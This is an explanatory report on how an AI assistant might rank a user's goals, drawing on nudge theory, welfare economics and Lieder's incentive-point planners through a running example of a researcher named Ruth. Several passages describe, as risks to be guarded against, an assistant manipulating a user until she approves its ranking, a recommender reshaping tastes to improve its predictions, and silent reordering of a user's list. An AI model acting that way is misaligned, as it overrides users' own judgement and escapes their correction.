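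Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have long proposed that all such steering should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This test rules out the outside measure but leaves open which of the other four standards to use, because Ruth judges differently on Sunday, on the morning itself and after the funder replies. Thaler and Sunstein fill the gap by describing bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This is a demanding version of the informed and calm chooser, so the test depends on whether such a chooser has definite preferences.

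Sunstein also sees value in impatience. It can push people to leave a bad job or finish a project that would otherwise drag on for years, and too much patience can mean that nothing gets done. Ruth's pull towards deadlines may be the only reason she files her expense reports, so an assistant that removed it completely would need another way to get them filed.

### Whether there is a rational self to recover

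In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that people who choose inconsistently may have no underlying consistent preferences for a planner to recover. They use "preference purification" to mean treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They say this assumes that every person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

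Inconsistency between choices doesn't show which of them is wrong. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Ruth's choices raise the same problem. She picks the application on 80% of quiet mornings and the report on 80% of mornings with a deadline, and the difference doesn't show which mornings reveal her real ranking.

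In the main argument, a man called Joe picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Thaler and Sunstein would say that his real preference is whatever he would choose with perfect reasoning and self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes, Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But he still has to judge how much pleasure is worth how much health, and they know of no procedure that would always settle this. If he can't settle it, he can follow Joe's slight pull towards whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning. So even a perfect reasoner's choices can depend on the arrangement of the counter, and in that case whoever arranges it has no hidden preference to respect.

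If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. That ranking would belong to an imaginary person, and it would be a stretch to say that Joe had held it all along.

This is a strong objection to a system that claims to have discovered what someone "really" wants, but it doesn't show that people never make mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clear. They think it reasonable to assume that customers would rather pay less when companies sell identical energy at different prices, and to call it a mistake when a complicated tariff leads someone to pay more. Ruth's time estimate is also a clear case, because it can be checked against how long the application takes. Another is filing a $200 claim instead of a $300 one when she could have safely filed the larger one first.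 Whether she should care more about the grant or the book chapter is less clear, and closer to the choice between cake and fruit.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, finds a similar limit even when he assumes an AI that is free of bias and draws correct conclusions from any data that exist. In easy choices, where one option is better by the person's own values or the two are equal, the AI makes deciding faster and more accurate. But when the person's values leave two options on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, the AI can't determine which is right and can only help the person commit to one. The same applies to choices that change people in ways they can't foresee, because the data needed to predict how they will value the result often don't exist.

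Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the same methods. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only a survey in which the patient gave inconsistent answers. The doctor can revise these into a consistent set to reach a decision, without believing that the patient had that set in mind. Ruth's assistant could treat its ranking the same way, as a simplification it needed in order to act. Her objection would then be a reason to change the ranking, whereas an assistant that took the ranking to be her true preferences would see her objection as further evidence of bias.

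### Using only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel propose a standard that does not rely on hidden preferences. They define x as unambiguously chosen over y if, roughly, the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. Under this standard, a planner should respect those choices and accept that the other comparisons have no clear answer. They show that it settles more comparisons than any other standard that never overrules a person's choices.

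To apply it, the planner separates the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how the planner evaluates the result. Examples are when the person chooses, how the options appear, and which one is the default. If Ruth always puts the grant ahead of reading a departmental newsletter, on Sundays and weekday mornings, with and without deadlines, the assistant can rank the grant higher without any theory about her biases. It could settle much of a long to-do list this way, because most of the items aren't close in priority.

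The standard gives no ranking of the report and the application, because Ruth sometimes picks each of them. If it is read strictly, a single slip in a thousand choices also makes a comparison ambiguous. A working system would have to relax the standard, for example by requiring the same choice at least 95% of the time in every kind of situation. Ruth's choices between the two tasks, at 80% and 20%, would still fall far short of that.

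The designer also has to decide whether a deadline is part of the option or part of the circumstances. For Tomas, filing a report by noon is a different option from filing it at one, because only the first keeps his account open. For Ruth, on a morning when a deadline has no consequence, the two are the same. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. If it would, as a car's colour would, it is part of the option. A frozen account passes this test and Ruth's sense of hurry does not, but the assistant still has to know that the account will freeze.

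Bernheim and Rangel also allow a planner to discard choices when there is good reason to, such as when the person was confused. This lets the standard settle more comparisons, but it brings back the question of who decides which choices to discard. The assistant would rank the application first if it discarded Ruth's choices on deadline mornings, and the report first if it discarded her Sunday statements as wishful.

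### Preferences that form along the way

All of these standards assume that Ruth's preferences exist before the assistant acts. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence from psychology and economics that people partly form their preferences as they act. After making a choice, people tend to like the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, particularly if they were unsure. If the assistant puts research ahead of teaching for six months and Ruth goes along with it, she may come to care more about research. The assistant's prediction of her preferences would then be right partly because the assistant had acted on it.

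Villiger, drawing on the philosopher Sharadin, describes the same mechanism in film recommendations. A service can make its predictions more accurate by learning a viewer's taste or by changing it. If it keeps suggesting one kind of film, and people come to like what is familiar, its predictions will improve whether or not they matched the viewer's taste at first. An accurate ranking is therefore weak evidence that the system has served a long-term user well.

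Kanwal and Tran propose that developers limit how a system may change people, as well as asking whether it satisfies them. They divide preferences into four layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to basic values. At nine o'clock Ruth's wants favour the report, while her goals and her sense of herself as a scientist favour the application. One limit concerns how much conflict of this kind the system may leave her with over time:

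γ⁰·D₀ + γ¹·D₁ + … + γᵀ·D_T ≤ ε

Each D is the disagreement between the person's layers at one moment, γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant conflict count for less, and ε is the most conflict allowed. A second limit, called reflective endorsement, compares how things went with what the person would want, given their preferences at the end.

A system could meet both limits by manipulating the user. If the assistant gradually talked Ruth out of caring about grants, her layers would stop disagreeing and she would approve of the result at the end. Kanwal and Tran therefore add further requirements, including protection against manipulation and distorted beliefs. Their proposal is a sketch, and nobody has yet shown how to measure these quantities in a real person. It is still useful because it shows that a user's later approval can't be the only test, since the system may have produced that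 approval.

Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often lead to it. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that ranks goals, because a list has to come in some order.

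### Autonomy, and the reply that every ranking steers

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can correct biases while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. Cosmos Institute's reply, *Brave New Nudge*, mainly argues that such an engine does the most damage when it works well. The argument relies on John Stuart Mill's view that people develop judgement by choosing, much as they develop muscles by using them. On this view, someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years still has every option but has lost the practice needed to refuse a recommendation sensibly. Better advice makes it more reasonable to defer to the engine and leaves the person less able to do without it.

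Cosmos Institute distinguishes agency, the ability to get what you want, from autonomy, which means setting the standards by which you judge what to want. Sunstein's system can increase agency while reducing autonomy, because it has to classify habits as biases or preferences, and in doing so it defines the unbiased person it is supposedly helping the user become. The impossibility result for inferring values from behaviour supports part of this objection, because it shows that behavioural data alone can't determine whether a habit is a bias or a preference.

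The evidence for lost judgement is thinner. Cosmos Institute cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams they took without it. The effect is serious, but the purpose of those assignments was to learn, and Ruth doesn't file expense reports to get better at filing them. The study's relevance depends on whether ranking one's goals is more like homework or more like filing. Choosing between a grant and a book chapter probably does develop a researcher's judgement, while choosing which of eleven emails to open first probably doesn't.

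The objection also applies to an assistant that copies Ruth's order perfectly and presents it each morning. This gives her as little practice as having her order corrected, because she doesn't have to decide in either case. The autonomy argument therefore favours an assistant that tells her how long each task will take and asks which she wants to do first over one that silently gets the order right.

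The standard reply is that steering is unavoidable. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, calls the arrangement of choices "pervasive and inevitable". A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and if customers tend to take whatever is there, there is no fact about "what they would have chosen anyway". On this view, the only reasonable course is to arrange the food to benefit customers. The same seems true of an assistant, which has to put something at the top of Ruth's list and so makes her more likely to do it.

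The reply is correct about influence, but it doesn't show that the order should rest on a judgement about Ruth's weaknesses. A list sorted by due date steers her too, but she knows the rule and can allow for it. When an assistant reorders a list to offset her impatience, she can allow for that only if she knows what it believes about her. An assistant can also ask Ruth what she wants, whereas a cafeteria director can't interview every customer before lunch. The cafeteria example is persuasive largely because the director has no better option. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper that treats the nudge debate as a small-scale version of the problem of relying on AI agents, makes this comparison directly.

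Sunstein's second reply is harder to answer. People also choose whether to choose, and deciding can be tedious. If Ruth would rather not order her own inbox, an assistant that insists on asking her is the paternalistic one. This seems right as long as she did make that decision and can reverse it. Her consent then justifies the steering, whether or not steering is inevitable.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

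OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, set out the aim of making them "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers". Needs can differ from requests, so this aim allowed either approach. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the revised version, models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by the company, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

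This amounts to a presumption in favour of stated preferences, though the word "ordinarily" means that other evidence can outweigh it. Ruth has given two instructions. On Sunday she said that the grant came first, and at nine on the day she asked the assistant to open the expense report. The presumption doesn't settle which instruction to follow. Two of the other values are relevant here, as human agency favours opening the report and care favours mentioning the grant. The assistant can do both by opening the report and saying in the same message that the application probably won't be finished if she starts with the report.

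### When to follow, question or correct

The choice between these responses depends partly on how much is at stake, which can be roughly calculated for Ruth. If the noon deadline has distorted her ranking, putting the application first gains her $1,800. If she has Tomas's reason to hurry, doing so loses her $700, because the report is then worth $2,700 and the application $2,000.

Suppose that Ruth does whatever the assistant puts first. Suppose also that a question costs her $5 worth of attention. If her order was a mistake, the question makes her change it half the time, and if she had a good reason, she keeps to it. The table shows the average gain compared with simply following her order:

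| Chance that her order is a mistake | Question it | Correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $85 | −$450 |
| 30% | $265 | $50 |
| 60% | $535 | $800 |
| 90% | $805 | $1,550 |

Asking Ruth is better than correcting her until the chance of a mistake reaches about 43%. Asking works well when evidence is weak because she knows whether she has a reason to hurry. The estimate from the chocolate experiment, lowered to account for ordinary good reasons, put the chance that a deadline explains a single choice like hers at about 29%, so the assistant should ask.

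The 43% depends on how much a false correction would cost. If filing late would cost Ruth $10,000, a false correction would lose her about $8,000, and the assistant would need to be about 90% sure before correcting her was better than asking. When the stakes are small, the assistant should neither correct her nor ask. If she could lose at most a $10 coupon, asking, which costs $5 and works half the time, could at best break even, however certain the assistant was.

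These figures use money as an outside measure and leave out Ruth's interest in deciding for herself. Including that interest would make a correction harder to justify, as would any doubt that she would notice and undo a wrong ordering.

Reversibility can matter as much as the size of the stakes, and it doesn't always favour the person's own order. Ruth has to start the application by 9.30 to finish it by five, but she can start the report as late as eleven. If she begins with the application and the report turns out to matter more, she can still switch and file the report on time. If she begins with the report, she has only half an hour to switch before the grant is out of reach. So while the assistant waits for an answer to its question, it has a good reason to suggest starting with the application.

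Evidence gives an assistant stronger grounds for correcting a person's factual estimates than for correcting their values. If the assistant knows that Ruth's last six applications each took longer than she expected, it can correct her estimate with some confidence, which is consistent with the argument of Infante and colleagues. It has no comparable evidence that she ought to care more about the grant than the chapter. When the order depends on a comparison like that, the assistant should follow what she says. If she has said different things at different times, it should ask her which matters more.

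Consent can justify a correction that the evidence alone would not. On an ordinary Sunday, Ruth might tell the assistant to keep her mornings for the grant without asking her each time. If the assistant then puts the application first, it is following her instruction, even if she would have picked something else that morning. Permission to warn her wouldn't cover rearranging the list without telling her. Both permissions should expire unless she renews them, because they reflect her preferences when she gave them, and the assistant may have changed those preferences since.

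If Ruth has given no permission, and a wrong order would be costly or hard to undo, the best-supported response is to ask her. If she has said she doesn't want her order questioned, the assistant should follow it and keep the estimate of seven and a half hours where she can see it.

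## Computing the order of goals

Even with a good estimate of what each goal is worth to Ruth, an assistant can't find the best order just by sorting her tasks. Depending on how long the application takes, sorting by deadline can make her miss the grant, and sorting by value or by value per hour can make her lose the $200 needlessly. The assistant has to compare whole sequences, because each task affects which others she still has time to finish.

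Falk Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen has developed the most complete method for computing the order of a person's goals. It computes the best sequence, then attaches points to each task so that the best next task also looks the most attractive. Computer scientists have also studied how to split or rearrange work so that someone with present bias will finish it.

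### From a to-do list to a plan

*Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method, and *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021) adapts it to longer lists. The user enters goals, each with a value, a deadline and a set of tasks, and says how many hours they want to work. Each task has a time estimate and may have its own deadline. The values are whatever numbers the user chooses. In one example, a student gives 5,000 to a master's degree, 1,000 to learning the mathematics of machine learning and 500 to a seminar.

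To allow for the planning fallacy, Stojcheski and colleagues multiply every time estimate by 1.39. They took the figure from a 1967 study of project planning because they had no better one. The software shows the student the longer estimate, so a task they expected to take three hours appears as "about 4 hours and 11 minutes". The planner models the actual duration as random, spread around the longer estimate.

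Each hour of work has a cost, and a goal pays out its value only when its last task is done. The planner can also choose to stop working, which has a small positive value, so it can drop a goal that isn't worth the effort. If tasks finish late, the goal's value shrinks to

value × 1 / (1 + p · h)

where h is the total lateness in hours and p sets how much each hour matters. With p = 1, a goal worth 600 is worth 300 if it is an hour late and 150 if it is three hours late. That may suit an expense report that the finance office will grudgingly accept on Monday. It doesn't suit a grant application, because the formula never reaches zero and most funders close their doors at the deadline.

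The planner then has to search for the best sequence. With n tasks there are 2ⁿ combinations of finished and unfinished tasks, so three goals with ten tasks each give more than a billion. Stojcheski and colleagues reduce this number with a two-level planner, which chooses a goal to pursue at the upper level and orders the tasks within that goal at the lower level. The same three goals then give 8 combinations of goals and 1,024 combinations of tasks for each goal, or 3,080 in all.

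The software hardly needs to search to order the tasks within a goal. If no task has a deadline, every order is equally good, because an hour of work carries the same penalty whenever it is done and the reward comes at the end. If some tasks have deadlines, the software takes the nearest deadline first. That rule works when there is time to meet every deadline but can fail otherwise. Suppose a ten-hour draft is due in five hours and a one-hour form is due in six. Doing the draft first makes both five hours late. Doing the form first makes only the draft late, by six hours.

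Deciding at two levels has a cost too, because the planner finishes one goal before it starts another. Stojcheski and colleagues give an example with two goals of equal value:

| Task | Hours needed | Due at hour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, first task | 1 | 1 |
| Goal 1, second task | 3 | 6 |
| Goal 2, first task | 2 | 3 |
| Goal 2, second task | 4 | 10 |

Alternating between the goals meets all four deadlines, while finishing goal 1 first means that the first task of goal 2 is completed at hour six, three hours late. Stojcheski and colleagues expect such losses to be small because the software recomputes the points after every task. But recomputing doesn't help here, because after the first task the planner still rates finishing goal 1 higher than switching to goal 2 and finishing that.

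A month later, *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) reported a more serious problem with the earlier version, which assumed that people could complete every task on time and gave the wrong points when they couldn't. The new version lets users mark sub-goals as essential or optional, and it compares sequences within small groups of tasks instead of relying on deadlines. It matched an exact but much slower method in every test case, and it handled 576 tasks across nine goals.

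### Incentive points

Let V\*(s) be the most value Ruth can still obtain from a situation s if she makes the best possible choices from then on. The situation includes which tasks she has finished and how much time is left. If doing task a takes her from s to s′, the incentive points for that task are

f\*(s, a) = E[V\*(s′)] − V\*(s)

where E means the average over how long the task might take. The points measure how much the task improves or worsens her prospects.

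The method assumes that people greedily choose the task with the best immediate payoff, after subtracting the effort, and ignore what comes later. With points attached, a task's appeal to such a person is its immediate payoff plus f\*. V\*(s) is the same for every task the person could start now, so the most appealing task is the one with the largest immediate payoff plus V\*(s′), which is also the task a perfect planner would pick.

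With the points added, the best task at each stage has a total of 0 and any worse task has a negative total. A path of zeros therefore looks better to Ruth than one with a loss on it, whether she ignores the future or gives it some weight b, so the designer doesn't need to know how strong her present bias is.

The formula also prevents people from earning points by repeatedly returning to the same situation. If an app gave Ruth ten points for every email she answered, she could earn more by writing emails that invite replies. Points that measure the change in her prospects cancel out when she returns to where she started. Lieder and colleagues rely on a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 for training machines. It shows that points of this form never change which plan is best.

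### A day with eight hours left

Suppose that on another day both of Ruth's tasks are due in eight hours. She values the grant application at 600 and thinks it needs five hours. She values the expense report at 40 and thinks it needs one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the work itself has no negative value and that a missed goal is worth nothing.

On her estimates she has two hours to spare. She can collect 640 whichever task she does first, so both have a total of 0 and the method has no preference. Multiplied by 1.39, the application takes 6.95 hours and the report 1.39. Together they need 8.34 hours, about 20 minutes more than she has, and the best she can do is finish the application and collect 600:

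| First task | Immediate payoff | Value still obtainable afterwards | Points f\* | Payoff plus points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 600 | 0 | 0 − 600 = −600 | 0 |
| Report | 40 | 0 | 0 − 600 = −600 | −560 |

If she does the report first, she has 6.61 hours left for a job that needs 6.95, so she gains 40 and loses 600. The points f\* are the same for both tasks, so she can tell which to do first only if the app combines the points and the payoff into one number.

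The best order depends on the multiplier. Below 1.33, Ruth can finish both tasks in either order. Between 1.33 and 1.6, she should do the application first. Above 1.6, she can't finish the application and should do the report. The thesis students who predicted 34 days and took 55 overran by a factor of about 1.62. If Ruth does the same, starting with the application, as the method advises, would leave her with neither task finished. A general figure such as 1.39 is a reasonable guess for a new user, but an assistant with a record of Ruth's past applications should use that instead.

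If the planner works in minutes and uses the random durations that Stojcheski and colleagues chose instead of fixed ones, there is about a 19% chance that both tasks fit, and the report's total rises from −560 to about −455. Those durations probably vary too little. The seven-hour application has a standard deviation of only about 20 minutes, and most people's overruns vary more than that.

The gap between the two orders also depends on the penalty for lateness. If the funder accepted late applications under the formula above with p = 1, an application finished 20 minutes late would still earn about 75% of its value, and the gap would shrink from 560 to about 112.

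Before showing the points, Stojcheski and colleagues add the payoff and shift every total by the same amount, so that the points on the whole list add up to the sum of the goal values. For Ruth this gives 600 for the application and 40 for the report, which happen to be the values she entered. But if the multiplier were 1.62, the same steps would give 340 for the report and 300 for the application. The order would be right, but she would see 300 points beside a task she could no longer finish. Another weakness is that tasks can get nearly equal points. The student's top three tasks for the day had 686, 684 and 683, which gives the student little reason to start with one over another.

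### The 2019 experiments

Lieder and colleagues began with a game in which players flew a plane between six cities and gained or lost points on each flight. The best route included a large loss, which people tend to avoid. Among 186 players, those without help lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those who saw payoffs adjusted by f\* gained a median of 5. Players who instead got a rule-of-thumb bonus for every flight towards the most profitable city did nearly as badly as those without help. The bonus was a little too large and had no matching penalty for flying away, so it made a bad shortcut look better than the best route. Points based on a rough estimate of V\* helped less than exact ones, but they did help, which is encouraging because real assistants will only ever have rough estimates.

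In a second version with 316 players, stars displayed the points. When the stars combined the points with the payoff, players went from losing $0.73 per round to gaining $0.17. When the stars showed only the points, players had to add the payoff themselves and did no better than without stars.

The best-known result comes from an experiment with a to-do list tool that assigned points to tasks. Participants had ten days to complete five writing assignments and received a $20 bonus only if they finished all five. According to Scientific American's *“Cognitive Prosthesis” Enhances Productivity*, 85% of those who used the tool finished, against 56% of those who didn't. The article gives the sample as 120 people, which is the number who signed up, but only 111 created an account. The 85% combines a group that saw the points as points (78.6% finished) and a group that saw them as dollars (92.3%).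 The 56% combines a group with a plain list (58.6%) and a group that got the same number of points for every task (53.6%).

The combined difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But each group had fewer than 30 people, and the difference between ordinary points and a plain list, which matters most to an app designer, could be due to chance. The dollar version may also have worked partly because a dollar figure beside a task looks like pay.

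The points mainly helped people begin. With points, 87% of participants completed a first assignment, compared with 60% without. Of everyone who completed one, 95% went on to finish all five, with or without points. This experiment doesn't show that points improve people's priorities, because everyone had to do all five assignments and the order made no difference to the bonus.

The last experiment did test priorities. The list had ten assignments in two projects that needed about the same amount of work, roughly an hour and a half each. One project paid $20 and the other paid $1. Some participants had a plain list, some had points in proportion to each task's length, and some had points from the full method, which came out negative for the $1 project:

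| | Worked on the $1 project | Finished the $20 project |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 32.6% | 34.9% |
| Points for length | 41.9% | 37.2% |
| Points from the full method | 11.1% | 42.2% |

The full method kept people away from the nearly worthless project. The differences in finishing the valuable one were too small to rule out chance. Awarding points for length, the obvious way to reward hard work, gave people just as much reason to work on the wrong project as on the right one.

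Participants with the full method didn't feel more manipulated or less free than the others, but only about 50 people answered those questions. Lieder and colleagues argue that points respect autonomy better than advice does, since the person can still do anything on the list. This argument holds only if people know where the points come from. In the first flight game, players didn't know that the payoffs they saw had been adjusted.

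### Later tests

Scientific American reported in 2019 that the researchers also planned field experiments. The follow-up papers by Stojcheski and Consul and *Leveraging AI for Effective To-Do List Gamification* (Consul, Stojcheski and Lieder, 2022) measured speed and accuracy, but not whether the software helped anyone. Nobody appears to have published a field test of the full method on people's own goals.

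The closest test, reported in *Gamification of Behavior Change* (2024), covered a single habit. Lieder, Chen and colleagues gave 142 people 40 days to build a habit of drinking water before meals. For 43 of them, a chatbot awarded and deducted points using a version of the same formula. They drank the water 14.71 times on average, compared with 11.64 times in each of two groups without points. All three groups improved by similar amounts on a questionnaire about how automatic the habit had become, and the group with points did no better than the others once the intervention ended.

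That may be acceptable for an assistant that someone uses every day, but a person who stops using it should expect to lose the benefit. The same paper cites a study which found that the point system of Habitica, a popular habit app, was harmful, so a badly designed system can be worse than none.

Lieder's group has also applied the idea to attention. *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work* (Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues, 2024) describes a desktop app that gives negative feedback when someone drifts from the goal they set for a work session and positive feedback when they return to it. The app improved people's focus but had no part in choosing their goals.

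Evidence from everyday use of planning apps is weaker, because people choose how much to use them. *How do people plan digitally* (2026) matched survey answers with the behaviour of 904 users of a smartphone planner. The most active users reported attaining more of their goals than the least active, but they didn't report a greater gain in happiness with their productivity or fewer productivity problems. Only 70 to 74 users answered the later questions, and people who reach their goals may be more likely to keep using a planner.

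### Splitting the work

In the writing experiment, the hard part was starting. An assistant can also help people start by making the first step smaller, which is an example of planning around a bias. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives a mathematical model of when this works.

One model of present bias represents a project as a network of steps, each with a cost, leading to a goal with a reward. Before each step, the person estimates the cost of every route to the goal, counting the next step at its full cost and multiplying all later costs by b, the present-bias factor. They also multiply the reward by b. They take the first step of the route with the lowest perceived cost, then repeat the calculation. If that cost exceeds the discounted reward, they quit.

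With b = 0.5, this is the same as counting present costs double. Suppose a task costs 16 and is followed by a reward of 30. Done all at once, the task feels like it costs 32, so the person abandons it even though it is well worth doing. Split into two steps of 8, it feels like 16 + 8 = 24 at the start and 16 at the second step. Both are below 30, so the person finishes.

Equal halves aren't the best split. At the start, the person faces the first step and also the prospect of the second, so the first should be smaller. Kleinberg and Oren derive the best sizes for any number of steps, and for this task they come to:

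| Split | Lowest b at which the person finishes | Share who finish if b is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 8, 8 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 6.5, 9.5 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 4.1, 5.2, 6.7 | 0.22 | 78% |

The even spread of b simplifies the math but isn't a finding about people, so the last column shows only the direction of the effect. A very small first step can do harm. If the steps were 2 and 14, anyone with a b between about 0.13 and 0.47 would start and then quit, having done the 2 for nothing. An assistant that always suggested "just five minutes" could leave Ruth with a folder of unfinished work.

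The model can also help identify the projects where Ruth most needs help. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort today and 50% more each day she waits. With b = 0.5, tomorrow's 1.5 units feel like 0.75, so she puts the task off, and she does the same each day. After ten days it takes almost 58 units. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any project in which present bias wastes effort on this scale must contain a large structure like this one, with many chances to postpone. An assistant could therefore look for tasks that Ruth can put off every day and that get harder as she does, such as reviewing a paper she read last week and is starting to forget.

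Removing options sometimes also helps. In another of their examples, a student on a three-week course has to complete two projects for a reward of 16. The effort is 1 in a week with no project, 4 in a week with one and 9 in a week with both. With b = 0.5, she leaves both projects for the last week, when the effort feels like 18, and drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes. Real intermediate deadlines made almost no difference in the replication by Hyndman and Bisin. The model also leaves out people's tendency to underestimate the work.

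Whoever rearranges a person's options also chooses which goal the arrangement serves. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctoral student, Alice, who can finish by three routes with total costs of 12, 13 and 17. Her present-bias parameter, b, is one third, and she changes her mind twice and ends up on the most expensive route. Her adviser, Bob, likes a project on the route that costs 13, and he can get her to do it by removing one later option. He can't offer her that route alone, because it would look too costly at the outset and she would quit. She starts only because she believes she will take the cheapest route, which she then abandons. If Bob instead removed the option that tempts her away from the cheapest route, she would finish at a cost of 12. The same calculation can therefore serve either Alice's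 goals or Bob's.

Belova and colleagues prove that finding the best few options to remove is computationally hard in general, but this matters little for one person's day. With 20 possible steps, there are only 1,350 ways to remove up to three, and a computer can try them all.

### Points or smaller steps

| | Incentive points | Splitting or removing steps |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth sees | A number beside each task | Different tasks |
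| What the designer has to estimate | Goal values and durations | The same, and roughly how strong her present bias is |
| What it depends on | The points feel like a real reward | She can stop between steps, so that later ones feel distant |
| Evidence | Paid experiments lasting days or weeks | Mostly proofs |

The designer can partly compensate for not knowing b. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes extensions of the model in which b changes from step to step or the designer knows only the range it falls in. Splitting for a stronger bias than Ruth has usually requires little of her beyond some extra planning, whereas points she doesn't care about have no effect.

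Kleinberg and Oren propose placing rewards at intermediate steps, an idea that *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016) also discusses. In the example of the undivided task, the task feels like 32 against a reward of 30. An immediate reward worth 1 closes this gap of 2, because anything felt at once counts double.

The timing of a reward may also matter. *Breaking Procrastination Down* suggests that expecting a reward makes starting a task more attractive, while receiving one after an effort may help people continue. If so, points displayed beside a task should mostly help people start, as they did in the 2019 writing experiment.

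Ruth has 8.34 hours of work and eight hours to do it, so neither approach lets her finish both tasks that day. She can only use points to choose which one to give up. She could have finished both if an assistant had split the application and got her to do half an hour of it the day before.

### When the goal values are wrong

The theorem behind incentive points guarantees that they won't divert Ruth from the plan that is best according to the values in the system. In the 2019 experiments the researchers set those values at $20 and $1, but an assistant gets them from Ruth or infers them from what she does.

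If the goal values are badly wrong, the points make her decisions worse. Suppose a system has learned from her deadline mornings that the report is worth 600 and the application 40. The same arithmetic then gives the report 0 and the application −560, so she sees a strong recommendation to repeat her mistake. A goal she forgot to mention effectively has a value of zero. In the version by Consul and colleagues, the software divides each goal's value among its sub-goals and then among their tasks, so the tasks under a goal she overvalued in an ambitious mood get extra points.

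The scale of the numbers can matter too. If the planner subtracts 10 for each hour of work, the application is worth about 530 after 6.95 hours. If Ruth likes small numbers and enters 60 and 4 in place of 600 and 40, her priorities are the same, but both tasks are now worth less than zero and the planner would advise her to stop working. Stojcheski and colleagues' software checks that values fall within a set range, which catches extreme entries but not a user whose numbers are all somewhat low.

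An error matters more when the goals have similar scores. On the eight-hour day, Ruth could have overvalued the application almost fifteenfold and it would still belong first. The grant and the book chapter are much closer, at 80 and 65 points. If she has time for only one, the planner selects the grant. But when she marks the grant down to 56 on the evening of a rejection, the chapter scores higher, and the display doesn't show that her rating on one bad evening changed the order.

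The planner can find these weak points by changing one input at a time and checking whether the order changes. For Ruth's eight-hour day, the application stays first as long as its value is above 40, but a multiplier of 1.3 makes the order irrelevant and a multiplier of 1.62 reverses it. If an assistant could ask her only one question that morning, it should ask how much of the application is left to write.

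## Showing the ranking so that the user can disagree

On the morning when the application needs seven and a half hours, the assistant works out that Ruth can't finish it if she starts with the expense report. How it tells her this affects whether she changes the order of her tasks and how easily she can correct the assistant if it has made a mistake.

### Six ways to deliver the same advice

| Format | What Ruth sees | How she can disagree |
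|---|---|---|
| Silent reordering | The application at the top of her list, with no comment | Only by noticing that the order isn't hers |
| Reordering with a reason | The application at the top, with "Your last six applications ran over. This one will probably take until 4.30, so it won't fit after the report." | By disputing the reason |
| Both orders | "Report first: both done, but the application is half an hour late. Application first: done by 4.30, and you lose the $200." | By choosing her own order, knowing what it costs |
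| Question before ranking | "How much of the application is left to write?", and no list until she answers | There is nothing to disagree with yet |
| Delay | She opens the report, and the assistant holds it back for ten minutes | By overriding the delay or waiting it out |
| Teaching | On Friday: "Three times this month you started with the nearest deadline and missed something you had rated higher." | By explaining what happened on those days |

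If the system reorders Ruth's goals without telling her, both she and the system can miss a mistake. Suppose she finished the application on paper last night. The system hasn't stated a claim that she can dispute, so she just sees a list that looks odd. If she follows it anyway, her choice will look like agreement.

If Ruth sees a reason for the ranking, she can check it: she can agree that her last six applications ran over, but reply that this one only needs typing in. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) notes that explanations in recommender systems have mostly covered one item at a time, and proposes answering "Why is item A ranked higher than item B?" instead. The method looks for the entries in a user's profile that contributed to the order of the two items. For Ruth, these might be her statement on Sunday and the six overruns. The reason has to be one that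 affected the ranking, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any order. If Ruth corrects a reason that played no part in the ranking, the ranking won't change.

Delay works badly here because Ruth has to start the application by 9.30, and ten idle minutes would use up a third of her slack. It suits decisions that a change of mood might reverse.

### What happened when a chatbot gave advice

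The most direct evidence on these formats comes from *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a report by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy. It describes experiments with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI. A second could consult a chatbot called Pip, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to consult Pip before answering, and a fourth had to consult a Pip instructed to prompt reflection and not to give answers.

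Everyone faced four scenarios, each of which tested one bias:

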